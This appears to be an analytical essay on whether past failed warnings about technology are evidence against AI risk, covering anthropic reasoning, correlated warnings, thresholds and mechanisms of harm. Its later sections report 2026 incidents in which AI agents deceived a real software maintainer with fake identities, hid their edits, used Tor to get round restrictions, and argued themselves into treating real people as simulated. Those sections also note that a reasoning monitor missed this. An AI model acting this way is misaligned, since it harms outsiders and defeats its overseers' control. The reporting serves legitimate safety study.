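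If an anthropic shadow applied to old warnings about technology, humanity's survival would not be evidence about the risk of extinction. Suppose that people have lived through twenty dangerous technologies. The chance of surviving all twenty was about 12 percent if each had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and about 82 percent (0.99^20) if each had a 1 percent chance. Survival is nearly seven times as probable at the lower risk, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now be about 87 percent confident in the lower one. A believer in the anthropic shadow would reply that anyone doing this calculation is bound to find that humanity survived, whatever the risk was, so the probability should stay at 50 percent.

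The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill has studied Earth and knows as much about its eruptions as Jack does. She can obviously treat Earth's long survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare, since she would still have been around if one had killed everyone on Earth. The main thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see why that should change what he concludes about eruptions.

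Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the figure of 5.5. But that figure describes what survivors would probably find if the risk were 50 percent. To infer the risk from what they find, they also need to consider how likely they were to survive at each level of risk. Suppose geologists find two eruptions in 22 periods, a rate of 1 in 11, and nine out of ten eruptions kill everyone. If the risk were 50 percent per period, people would have about a 2 in a million chance of surviving all 22 periods. If it were 1 in 11, they would have about a 15 percent chance. Counting both survival and the two eruptions, the record is about 5,000 times as probable at the lower risk.

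Rose shared *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called Trammell compared survival to dry weather. After a long spell without rain, people should start to think that rain is rare where they live, and the same reasoning works for disasters that would have killed them. Trammell also gave an example in which the world lasts at most two years and the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50 percent or 10 percent. In that case, the two best-known theories of how to reason from one's own existence agree that surviving the first year lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50 percent to about 36 percent.

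A small anthropic shadow may remain. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden showed that one of those theories gives 38.5 percent instead of 36 if two planets are at risk rather than one. He thinks the effect could become large only for people who compare themselves solely with others at the same stage of history, and Trammell doubts anyone has defended that approach. Thomas acknowledges that his analysis depends on theoretical choices that philosophers dispute.

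The critics seem to have the better argument, so sceptics can count humanity's survival in their favour. But survival is weaker evidence when the risks being compared are smaller. Surviving twenty dangers favours a risk of 1 percent each over 10 percent each by nearly seven to one, but it favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only 1.2 to one, and a 1 percent chance of human extinction would still be alarming.

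The anthropic shadow also can't explain why disasters that would have left survivors didn't happen. If the eruption in the example left survivors on 99 of every 100 planets it struck, observers would find an eruption in 49.7 percent of their planets' histories, close to the true 50 percent. Most warnings on lists of past panics were about disasters some people would have survived. If Y2K had brought down society, or a nuclear war had killed a hundred million people, many others would have lived to record it.

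### Fixing the sources before looking at the outcomes

One of Thomas's examples suggests how to make a better list. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet will learn almost nothing about the diet, because he could probably have found ten even if it was unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had lived to 100, he would have good evidence for it. In the same way, someone studying warnings should decide where to look, and in which years, before finding out what happened.

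The 2023 proposal for a dataset of past warnings, *please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, names useful facts to record about each case but has no rule for finding the cases. One reply suggested grey goo, because it seemed the false panic most like the fear of AI. This is how most lists grow, and it selects cases by their outcome. A fairer procedure might go like this:

1. Choose sources that published warnings before anyone knew the outcomes, such as two national newspapers, a general science journal and the record of a parliament. Choose the years too, for instance 1900 to 1980, ending long enough ago for most predictions with a date to have come due.
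2. Write down the search terms and the rule for including a warning, such as the tests of unprecedentedness, control, scale and expertise.
3. Draw issues at random and copy out every warning that meets the rule, however dull it is.
4. Draw a separate sample of new technologies from the patent records of the same years, and note which ones nobody warned about, since lists of panics leave these out.
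5. Ask people who did not collect the warnings to score them, using the same standards for false alarms, averted harms and unresolved cases throughout.
6. Publish the whole list, including the cases that are awkward for the person who paid for it.

Some selection bias would remain. Newspaper editors prefer frightening stories and famous names, and governments keep some warnings secret. A reader of 1944 newspapers would have found nothing about the physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. Using several kinds of source would reduce the effect of editors' preferences, but secret warnings would have to come from archives that governments opened later.

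The list would also need to be long. If no warning on it had come true, it would need 29 settled, independent cases to make a 10 percent success rate implausible, meaning that such a rate would produce this record less than 5 percent of the time. For a 1 percent rate, it would need 299. Few of the familiar warnings closely resemble those about AI, so even a large search might not find enough cases.

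## Counting warnings that are not independent

Even a fairly chosen list of warnings can overstate the evidence if some of them repeat others. For example, someone who reads the same news agency story in ten newspapers has read only one report. The effective number of warnings is the number of independent warnings that would provide as much information as the related ones on the list. It can be much smaller than the number of entries.

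This correction weakens the sceptics' case if the old warnings had a common cause, because many failed warnings then count as only a few. It also weakens the case for worrying about AI if today's experts learned their fears from each other. It is harder to say which side's case is weakened when someone keeps repeating a warning about one danger that hasn't struck yet.

### One bomb and many warnings

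Von Neumann, Anders, Speer, Morgenthau and Schell would all have looked right if the United States and the Soviet Union had fought a nuclear war in the mid-1980s. Strictly, all five warnings are unresolved, but people who list failed predictions often count warnings like these as failures. Counting five separate failures is misleading because they all depend on the same fact, that no such war happened. If the war had happened, it would have been just as misleading to count the warnings as five separate proofs that clever people can foresee a catastrophe.

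Warnings can also fail because of the same mistake. For example, a list that includes several of the failed famine predictions counts one mistake about farming several times.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. A pollster who interviews all five members of four households learns less than one who interviews twenty strangers, because members of a family tend to agree. If there are n cases and the average correlation between two of them is r, then

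effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The correlation between two warnings' outcomes is 0 if knowing one outcome doesn't help in guessing the other, and 1 if the outcomes always match. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the effective number of warnings from the variance of an average. The average of n independent measurements, each with variance v, has a variance of v/n, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If every pair has a correlation of r, less of the error cancels, and the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent measurements that would give the same variance.

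If r is 0.3, the twenty failed warnings in the earlier example count as about three independent warnings (20/6.7). The table gives the rounded effective number for other correlations.

| Correlation | Twenty warnings count as | Next warning, by Laplace's rule | Next warning, starting from 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 11% | 3.7% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 20% | 4.3% |
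| 0.5 | 2 | 25% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 33% | 4.8% |

A correlation of 0.3 therefore raises the estimate from 4.5 to 20 percent for someone who uses Laplace's rule, but only from 2.5 to 4.3 percent for someone who started with a moderately held expectation of 5 percent. The twenty failures had lowered the second person's estimate only a little, so giving them less weight raises it only a little. The largest proportional increase, from 0.21 to 4 percent, is for someone who started with the assumption most favourable to sceptics, an even chance that such warnings never come true.

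Adding more cases of the same kind hardly helps. If r is the correlation between warnings, the effective number of independent warnings cannot exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred warnings count as about 3.3 independent ones, and so do a million. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that upper bounds of this sort "tend to be remarkably low". A sceptic who wants a stronger list needs warnings that could have failed for different reasons.

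Nobody has measured r for warnings about technology, so the 0.3 is an illustration. Kohli (2026) measured it for AI models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority view 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have matched it 99.99 percent of the time. This method is hard to apply to warnings about technology because it used 1,000 questions with known answers for every judge, while a warning has at most one outcome and many don't have one yet.

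The formula is also only an approximation because it treats every pair of warnings as equally related, so it is better to look for clusters than to guess an average correlation. Suppose that five of the twenty warnings are about the same nuclear war and always come out alike, while the other fifteen are unrelated to them and to each other. The average correlation is about 0.05, and the formula gives an effective number of 10. But a reader who spots the cluster can count it as one warning, which gives a total of 16.

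Even a correct average correlation between warnings would not determine how likely they all are to fail. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews research showing that groups with the same correlations between pairs of voters can differ greatly in how often the majority is right. If 30 percent of warnings came true, three independent ones would all fail 34 percent of the time. Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance that all twenty warnings come true or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. Every pair still has a correlation of 0.3, but the chance that all twenty fail is 21 percent.

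Mueller, a sceptic, thinks that past alarms shared a cause, the temperament of people who sound alarms, and that people who warn about AI share it too. If he is right, the warning about AI belongs inside the cluster, and the earlier failures are better evidence about it than unrelated failures would be, which reverses the correction. The formula discounts past failures only for causes that AI does not share. Whatever kept the superpowers from fighting in the Cold War is one such cause, since it has no obvious bearing on whether engineers can control an AI system. The discount therefore depends on what made the old warnings fail together, and Mueller would have to show that it was temperament.

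### Ten experts or one

Suppose ten experts warn about AI, and each warning has a likelihood ratio of two. If the experts are independent, the ratios multiply and raise the odds by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. A listener who began at 5 percent should end up at about 98 percent. If nine of them are only repeating the tenth, the factor is 2, and she should end up at about 9.5 percent.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses two examples to argue against judging a view only by how many people hold it. A guru's slavish followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own opinion. A rumour is no more credible from the fourth person than from the first if all four heard it from the same place. The principle behind these examples is that opinions which are not independent add no weight. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not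 true in general.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who cheats on an exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Beth and Chad agree with each other but not with Anna. If Chad copied Beth, it seems that his answer shouldn't count. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that Chad might have checked Beth's working first, or at least checked that she was good at logic. In that case, his copying is some evidence that her answer is right.

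Barnett's own test is whether the listener could have predicted the agreement in advance. He imagines that Dawn tells the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people all go by how the chickens strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When Dawn calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, the two answers are equally likely to be right, because anyone who has heard one of the millions can predict what the rest will say.

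People who have never met can still hold opinions that aren't independent. In 2007, economists who had never spoken could have reached the same reassuring view of the banks because they had learned the same theories and read the same balance sheets. Dietrich and List make this point about courts in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, since every juror's vote depends on what came out at the trial. A bigger jury may interpret the evidence better, but it can't make up for misleading evidence.

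Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give a numerical example of a milder case. You think there is a 50 percent chance of a storm tomorrow, weather reports are right 80 percent of the time, and your friends pass them on imperfectly. When one friend predicts a storm, your estimate should rise to 68 percent. When a second friend agrees, it should rise to 82 percent if the two saw different reports, but only to 76 percent if they saw the same one. The second friend still adds some evidence in that case, because you can be surer what the report said. But if all your friends saw the same report, then however many of them agree, your estimate should not exceed 80 percent, the report's own reliability.

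Many of the people who warn about AI trained in the same field, know each other and use the same arguments. A thousand signatures on an open letter are therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements, and perhaps no stronger than a handful. An expert who tried to refute the argument and failed adds more evidence than one who signed because a famous colleague had. So does someone whose friends and career would suggest the opposite opinion.

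Still, shared training evidently doesn't determine what people think about AI. Bengio and LeCun won the same prize for work on the same technology, but took opposite sides at the Munk Debate. Nobody could have predicted either man's view from his training alone, so by Barnett's test each opinion provides some independent evidence.

Sceptics' claims are not independent either. LeCun and Andreessen both rely on the Pessimists Archive for their history, so their accounts of how past panics turned out are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Similarly, the three articles from September 2026 provide little more evidence than one would if their writers drew on the same familiar examples.

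None of this makes an argument worse. If ten people repeat a sound proof, they are still right, and a listener who can follow the proof doesn't need to count them.

### The doctor and the tenth dose

Scott Alexander describes a different way to miscount in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, published in December 2024. A patient wants to try 100 mg of an experimental drug. His doctor says it may not be safe, but he takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient now thinks the doctor is a fraud who has been wrong three times, so he takes 1,000 mg and dies.

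The doctor was warning about one danger that would strike at an unknown dose, and the three safe doses showed only that this dose was above 500 mg. Alexander thinks many people make the patient's mistake about AI, counting each more powerful system that does no great harm as another failed prediction. He makes a similar point about the war in Ukraine. Suppose two theories are equally likely: either every new Western weapon carries a 2 percent risk of a Russian nuclear strike, or none carries any risk. After three weapons and no strike, the probability of the first theory should fall only from 50 to 48.5 percent.

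Alexander doesn't excuse everyone who keeps repeating a warning. He imagines a pundit called Penny Panic who says before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. Any drug becomes toxic at some dose, and the risk rises with the dose, but no similar law makes a dictatorship more likely at each election, so listeners should trust Penny less each time she is wrong.

Some of his readers were not convinced. One asked how many safe doses the doctor would need to see before admitting the drug was harmless. Another pointed out that every safe step must count at least slightly against the danger, even for someone who began by thinking it inevitable. These objections are fair, because if a warner treats no number of safe steps as evidence, nothing could show that the warning was false.

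A calculation can show how much each side can justifiably claim. Suppose a technology will develop in ten steps. There is a 50 percent chance that no step is dangerous and a 50 percent chance that one of them is the threshold at which disaster strikes. If there is a threshold, it is equally likely to be any of the ten steps. The chance of disaster at the first step is therefore half of 10 percent, or 5 percent.

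After nine safe steps, eleven drawers remain, and only one of them stands for a step. The sceptic is right that the danger is now much less likely to exist, because its probability has fallen from 50 percent to 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. But the risk of the next step has risen from 5 percent to the same 9 percent, so the doctor is also right that the next dose is riskier than the first.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) give the general formulas in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. If the chance that a threshold lies somewhere in n steps starts at L, then after i safe steps the chance that it is still ahead is L(n − i)/(n − iL), and the chance that the next step crosses it is L/(n − iL).

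They also discuss a Graham Greene novel in which a rich man invites six guests to pull crackers from a barrel. He says that five crackers contain cheques and one contains a bomb, though he may be lying. One guest rushes to go first because she thinks the odds will never be so good again. If there is an even chance that the bomb is a hoax, each guest's risk before anyone starts is 1 in 12, whatever their place in the queue. Once five guests have survived, the sixth faces a risk of 1 in 7.

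Falk and her co-authors gave 61 students problems about searching a desk for a letter and waiting for a late bus. Only 12 saw both that the overall chance of success falls after each failed try and that the chance on the next try rises. In an argument about AI, each side may well have noticed only one of these changes.

The figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions, as a few variations show.

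| Assumption at the start | Chance the danger is real, after nine safe steps | Risk of the first step | Risk of the tenth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of a threshold, equally likely at any of 10 steps | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| The same, but the likelihood rises evenly, so that step 10 is ten times as likely as step 1 | 15% | 0.9% | 15% |
| 90 percent chance of a threshold, equally likely at any of 10 steps | 47% | 9% | 47% |
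| Even chance of a threshold, equally likely at any of 100 steps | 48% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Even chance that every step has the same 10 percent risk, otherwise none | 28% | 5% | 2.8% |

The last row, Penny's case, starts with the same 5 percent risk as the top row, but nine safe steps lower the risk of the tenth instead of raising it. A reader who knows only that nine warnings have failed can't tell which row applies.

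The row with 100 steps is a problem for both sides. If the scale is that long, nine safe steps provide almost no reassurance about the overall danger, but they also give no reason to fear the tenth step in particular.

Alexander's defence of the doctor works best if a threshold is certain to exist somewhere. He argues that AI has one, because it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. That seems right, but it is a low threshold. Someone can accept that AI will help criminals at some level of ability and still doubt that people would lose control of it at any level. For that more severe danger, people disagree about how likely a threshold is to begin with.

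### How to tell which kind of dependence is present

The best test of whether old warnings are independent is whether one event could have made several of them come true, or one correction would have refuted them all. By this test, the nuclear warnings are far from independent. The three clear false alarms, about trains, the Large Hadron Collider and the collapse of society in 2000, each rested on a different mistake, so they count as nearly three separate failures.

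Agreement among living experts is harder to interpret. Pilditch and colleagues point out that three sources may give matching reports because they used the same evidence, because they conferred, or because they have similar backgrounds. The agreement can look identical in all three cases. One way to tell them apart is to see whose opinions change together. If an influential experiment turns out to be flawed, people who relied on it should all become less worried at once, while those with evidence of their own should not. People who got their opinion from a respected colleague may change their minds when the colleague does.

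Shared mistakes show a lack of independence more clearly than shared conclusions do. All nine of Kohli's AI judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. If ten experts on AI repeat the same misquoted figure, they probably relied on the same source. If they reach similar conclusions from different evidence and disagree about the details, their agreement is stronger evidence.

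Someone who claims to be in the doctor's position should have named the danger, and the scale it depends on, before the safe steps were taken. There should also be a reason why the risk rises along that scale. A person who feared famine, then Japan and then computers has not been warning about one threshold. The odds the warner gave also matter. A doctor who put the risk at 5 percent for each of nine doses should have expected a 63 percent chance of seeing no harm, but one who said 90 percent each time was clearly wrong.

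Early symptoms can help settle whether a threshold exists. A drug that kills at 1,000 mg may well make people ill at 500, so a patient who feels healthy at 500 has better evidence of safety than one who merely survived. This is true only of dangers that produce early signs, and the bomb in Greene's barrel would have produced none.

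## Testing whether the danger from AI works differently

People who worry about AI often concede that most earlier warnings about technology were wrong, but argue that AI would do harm in a different way. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, made this argument to Canadian members of parliament. In his testimony on openparliament.ca, he agrees that many people who warned about past technologies were wrong, though not those who feared nuclear weapons. But he thinks a system that could do our thinking for us, and so "automate the process of automation", is "different in kind".

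If he is right, the old failures are weak evidence, just as a long record of sound bridges is weak evidence that a new medicine is safe. But people who warn about AI worry about different things. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort the harms that AI could do to whole societies by who would be responsible for them. Their six types, some of which are very old worries applied to AI, include weapons that governments build on purpose, products that turn out worse than their makers expected, and harms that nobody in particular is to blame for.

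### Four ways a technology could bring disaster

The table compares four mechanisms that writers on technology have had in mind.

| Mechanism | Who or what chooses the harmful act | What could prevent it | The AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive power in human hands | A person or a government | Deterrence, treaties, keeping the means scarce | Someone uses AI to make a weapon |
| Social momentum that no one directs | Nobody, since each person does what competition rewards | An agreement that binds everyone at once | Companies automate until people have no say |
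| Systems too complex to understand | Nobody, since the parts interact in ways no one foresaw | Testing, simpler designs, a way to switch off | Programs set off a crash in a market |
| A system that pursues goals its operators did not intend | The system, which picks its own steps | Giving it the right goal, or being able to stop it | An AI system evades the people in charge of it |

Critch and Russell tell a story about momentum, and most of it resembles Ellul's account of technology. In it, companies automate their managers and then nearly everyone else, because any firm that keeps its human staff falls behind. The automated companies come to trade mostly with each other, and they use up farmland and drinking water before people can agree on when and how to shut them down.

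Excessive complexity has already done damage on a small scale. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars in US stock market value within minutes. People then reversed the crash.

The earlier warnings can be assigned to the same four mechanisms.

| Warning | Human hands | Momentum | Complexity | Unintended goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
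| Schell on nuclear weapons | yes | no | no | no |
| Morgenthau on nuclear war | yes | partly | no | no |
| Anders on the bomb | yes | no | partly | no |
| Von Neumann on a finite earth | yes | yes | no | no |
| Speer on technology and war | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ellul on technique | no | yes | no | no |
| Heisenberg on technical civilisation | no | yes | no | no |
| Y2K and the collapse of society | no | no | yes | no |
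| Drexler on grey goo | partly | no | no | partly |
| Wiener on learning machines | no | no | yes | yes |

A few of these verdicts are debatable. Grey goo gets a "partly" for unintended goals because the machines would keep copying themselves when nobody wanted them to, but would not choose between ways of doing it. The warnings about coffee, trains, alternating current and the Large Hadron Collider don't fit any of the four. People feared coffee for the talk it encouraged, trains for their effect on the nerves, alternating current for its shocks, and the collider for a possible physics accident.

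Bourgon's reply therefore defends some warnings about AI much better than others. The warning that AI will help terrorists make a plague is about destructive power in human hands. The table includes many earlier warnings of that kind, and their record still applies to this one because the mechanism isn't new. Only Wiener, and perhaps Drexler, gave an earlier warning similar to the one that people will lose control of AI systems themselves.

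### Wiener and the wrong purpose

Wiener's 1960 paper counts against the claim that no earlier warning resembled today's. Critch and Russell summarise his worry as the difficulty of making sure that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what people want. Wiener's machines do harm without rebelling. For example, the one in a bottle factory ruins the factory's owner by doing exactly what he programmed it to do.

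Bourgon's point about automating automation isn't new either. Critch and Russell credit the mathematician I. J. Good with warning in 1966 that machines might improve themselves so rapidly that people would lose control.

Whether Wiener was right depends on which of his claims we judge. He said that learning machines would outplay the people who built them and act faster than people could follow, and both have happened. He also said that machines would carry out instructions in ways nobody wanted, and AI developers now report this regularly. The disaster he feared has not happened, but he expected it only if a machine could do a great deal in the world and people could not stop it in time.

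For most of the years since 1960, no machine met the first condition. Wiener's best example was a program that played checkers. The absence of harm in those decades is therefore not evidence against him. The main warning seems to have been untested until recently, so it is unresolved rather than a false alarm.

A sceptic can fairly ask when people should stop heeding Wiener's warning, and the answer should depend on something they can observe. If systems able to plan and act on their own were in wide use for twenty years and kept getting more capable, while their unintended actions became rarer and less serious, the warning would look like a false alarm or a danger that engineers had dealt with. Such systems have only just come into wide use, so it is too early to tell.

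### Every generation had its reason

The sceptic's best reply is that earlier writers also gave a mechanism and did not just assert that this time was different. Ellul explained why modern technique had broken with the past, Anders why the bomb was not a tool, von Neumann why the planet had become too small, and Wiener why people could no longer dismiss Samuel Butler's fear of machines.

Claims that a technological upheaval is inevitable have an equally long history. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces them to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams generalized from the rapid doubling of coal output to a law of accelerating progress, which he later extended to thought. He expected the curve to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called a transformation by superhuman machine intelligence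 inevitable. He added that the technical process behind it could not yet be predicted and was "not important".

The political scientists Fisher and Severini conclude that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how history works, and only partly about the technology. They note that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood and calls himself "mildly depressed". His remark strongly supports John Mueller's view that alarm comes from the temperament of alarmists, though a gloomy person's warning can still be correct.

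In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary describes another recurring pattern. Effective warnings present a threat as urgent, neglected and able to cross borders, and they come from people with inside knowledge, often people who helped build the technology. Warnings about AI fit this description well. They also tend to treat the technology as a force from outside society, which most scholars of technology think is a mistake.

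Zachary's model for the pattern is the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs of a new type might be possible. Six years later they existed. The letter was misleading about Germany, which never made a sustained attempt to build such a bomb, but its central warning was correct. So a warning can follow the pattern and still be true. Zachary does not say that warnings about AI are false. He wants his colleagues to take more seriously the constraints that technology puts on people. He finds the same sense of inevitability in the 1990s, when people were sure that the World Wide Web would benefit everyone.

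Since every generation could give a reason, the reasons themselves have to be checked. A difference is worth taking seriously if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone specified it in advance, before the events that are supposed to confirm it.
2. People can observe whether it is present.
3. It bears on the route to harm, so that the danger would be smaller without it.

A difference that fails these conditions is ritual, meaning that people cite it because the occasion calls for it. Vinge's claim of inevitability fails because he declined to say how the outcome would come about. The Victorian doctors named something new and measurable, the speed of trains, but had no good evidence that it caused madness. The man who sued over the Large Hadron Collider made a claim specific enough for physicists to show that it was wrong.

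Von Neumann's warning passes this test. He pointed out that the distance between countries was shrinking relative to the reach of their weapons. Anyone could check this by comparing the range of a missile with the size of a continent, and it made an obvious difference to who would die in a war. The world has survived anyway. A real difference means that past cases without it should count for less as evidence, but it doesn't mean that disaster will follow.

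### The July 2026 incident

People claim that AI differs from earlier technologies because it chooses its own steps towards a goal. When something blocks one route, it looks for another, including routes its operators would never have allowed. A faulty boiler can kill people, but it doesn't pursue a goal or look for ways around obstacles.

Wiener described the general idea in 1960, and researchers described a narrower version before anything like it happened outside a laboratory. In simulations run in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leading AI models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The people were fictional, and Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use at the time.

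In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave seven models an exercise in which they had to hack a simulated computer network to find a protected piece of data. The institute ran the exercise 122 times, with the real internet available and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as affected.

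In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, the Tor traffic set off a security alert, and the institute's staff stopped every run within an hour. They have found no resulting harm.

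Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. UK AISI thinks the agent did so just to complete the task, and accepts some of the blame. Faulty instructions in some runs implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, and none of the instructions ruled out using the internet against outsiders. But in other runs an agent behaved this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

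A more innocent explanation is that Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation. It did refer to the people it was attacking as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident with no connection to the internet. A model can't keep all of a long task in view at once, so it works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then let the model carry on, and separately asked it whether an attack would hurt a real person.

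With more of these edits, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it went on attacking just as often. With all 16 edits, it continued in all 25 trials. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported carrying on. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they admit that the evidence for this cause is indirect.

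Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether other models would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of trials, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and Opus 4.8 in 8 percent. Anthropic's later models did so in 1 percent or fewer. The drop could be an ordinary case of engineers fixing a fault, but the later models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is better conduct and how much is better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model usually stated, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated.

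### Other incidents, and what they have in common

Anthropic had investigated four incidents of its own by September 2026, and these did affect real systems. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a password or similar credential leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, an older model mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In all the exercises, the models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access.

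The company first described three of these cases as closer to operational failures, since the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that judgement after finding that the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding this. A search of about 481 million records of model activity found no other case as severe, and the company found no evidence in any of the four cases that a model had any goal beyond its assigned task. However, the monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the malicious package, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

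Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder conduct. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of their tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact details blank. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal.

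These incidents meet the first two conditions of the test, because people had described the behaviour years earlier and investigators could see it in the records. The evidence on the route to harm is only partial. Operators would lose control of a system for good only if it acted against their wishes and stayed beyond their reach once they had decided to stop it. The models did act against their operators' wishes, but they did not stay beyond reach in July, when AISI's staff shut everything down within an hour of the alert. Nobody died in any of these cases, and none came close to a catastrophe.

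In these incidents, the model pursued a goal that people had given it, but without the limits those people had assumed, much as in Wiener's bottle factory. The incidents don't support the popular fear that AI will develop ambitions of its own. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company, and found no confirmed instance.

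### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed case against treating AI as a special kind of danger in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI over decades, keep control of it, and manage its risks with methods similar to those they already have. The word doesn't imply that AI is trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

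Much of their argument is that new technology takes a long time to spread. A new laboratory method has to become a product, and then organisations have to reorganise around it. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Where mistakes can kill people, regulation and caution slow adoption further. On this view, people should have plenty of time to notice problems.

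They also respond to Wiener's worry, arguing that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs first, so nobody would trust it with large ones. They add that giving a system the right goals is only one way to keep it safe. Engineers can also limit its access, monitor it, and build in ways to shut it down. Organizations already use similar controls for other machinery and for staff who might make mistakes or steal.

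The incidents of 2026 support part of this. A maintainer refused the malicious code, a routine security alert exposed the agent, and AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access, all of which are ordinary precautions. AISI also points out that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on a person being alert.

But the argument assumes that people give a system more power only as it proves reliable, and the record on that is worse. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Anthropic admits that its testing before release showed no sign of misalignment this severe. If a government safety institute and a company that emphasizes safety both granted access too early, a firm in a hurry probably will too. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the failures were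 small, and that people learned from them before anything large went wrong.

Later in 2025 they narrowed the disagreement in a joint article with the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which rapid progress leads, in one ending, to human extinction. The two groups agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. They also agreed that AI able to match people at essentially everything would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. So the normal-technology view depends partly on a forecast that such systems are a long way off or will spread slowly.

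### Giving old cases partial weight

Earlier technologies can resemble AI in only some respects, so asking whether AI is "the same" or "different" is too crude. Statisticians face a similar problem when they use an old clinical trial to help interpret a new one with somewhat different patients. One solution is to count each old patient as a fraction of a new one.

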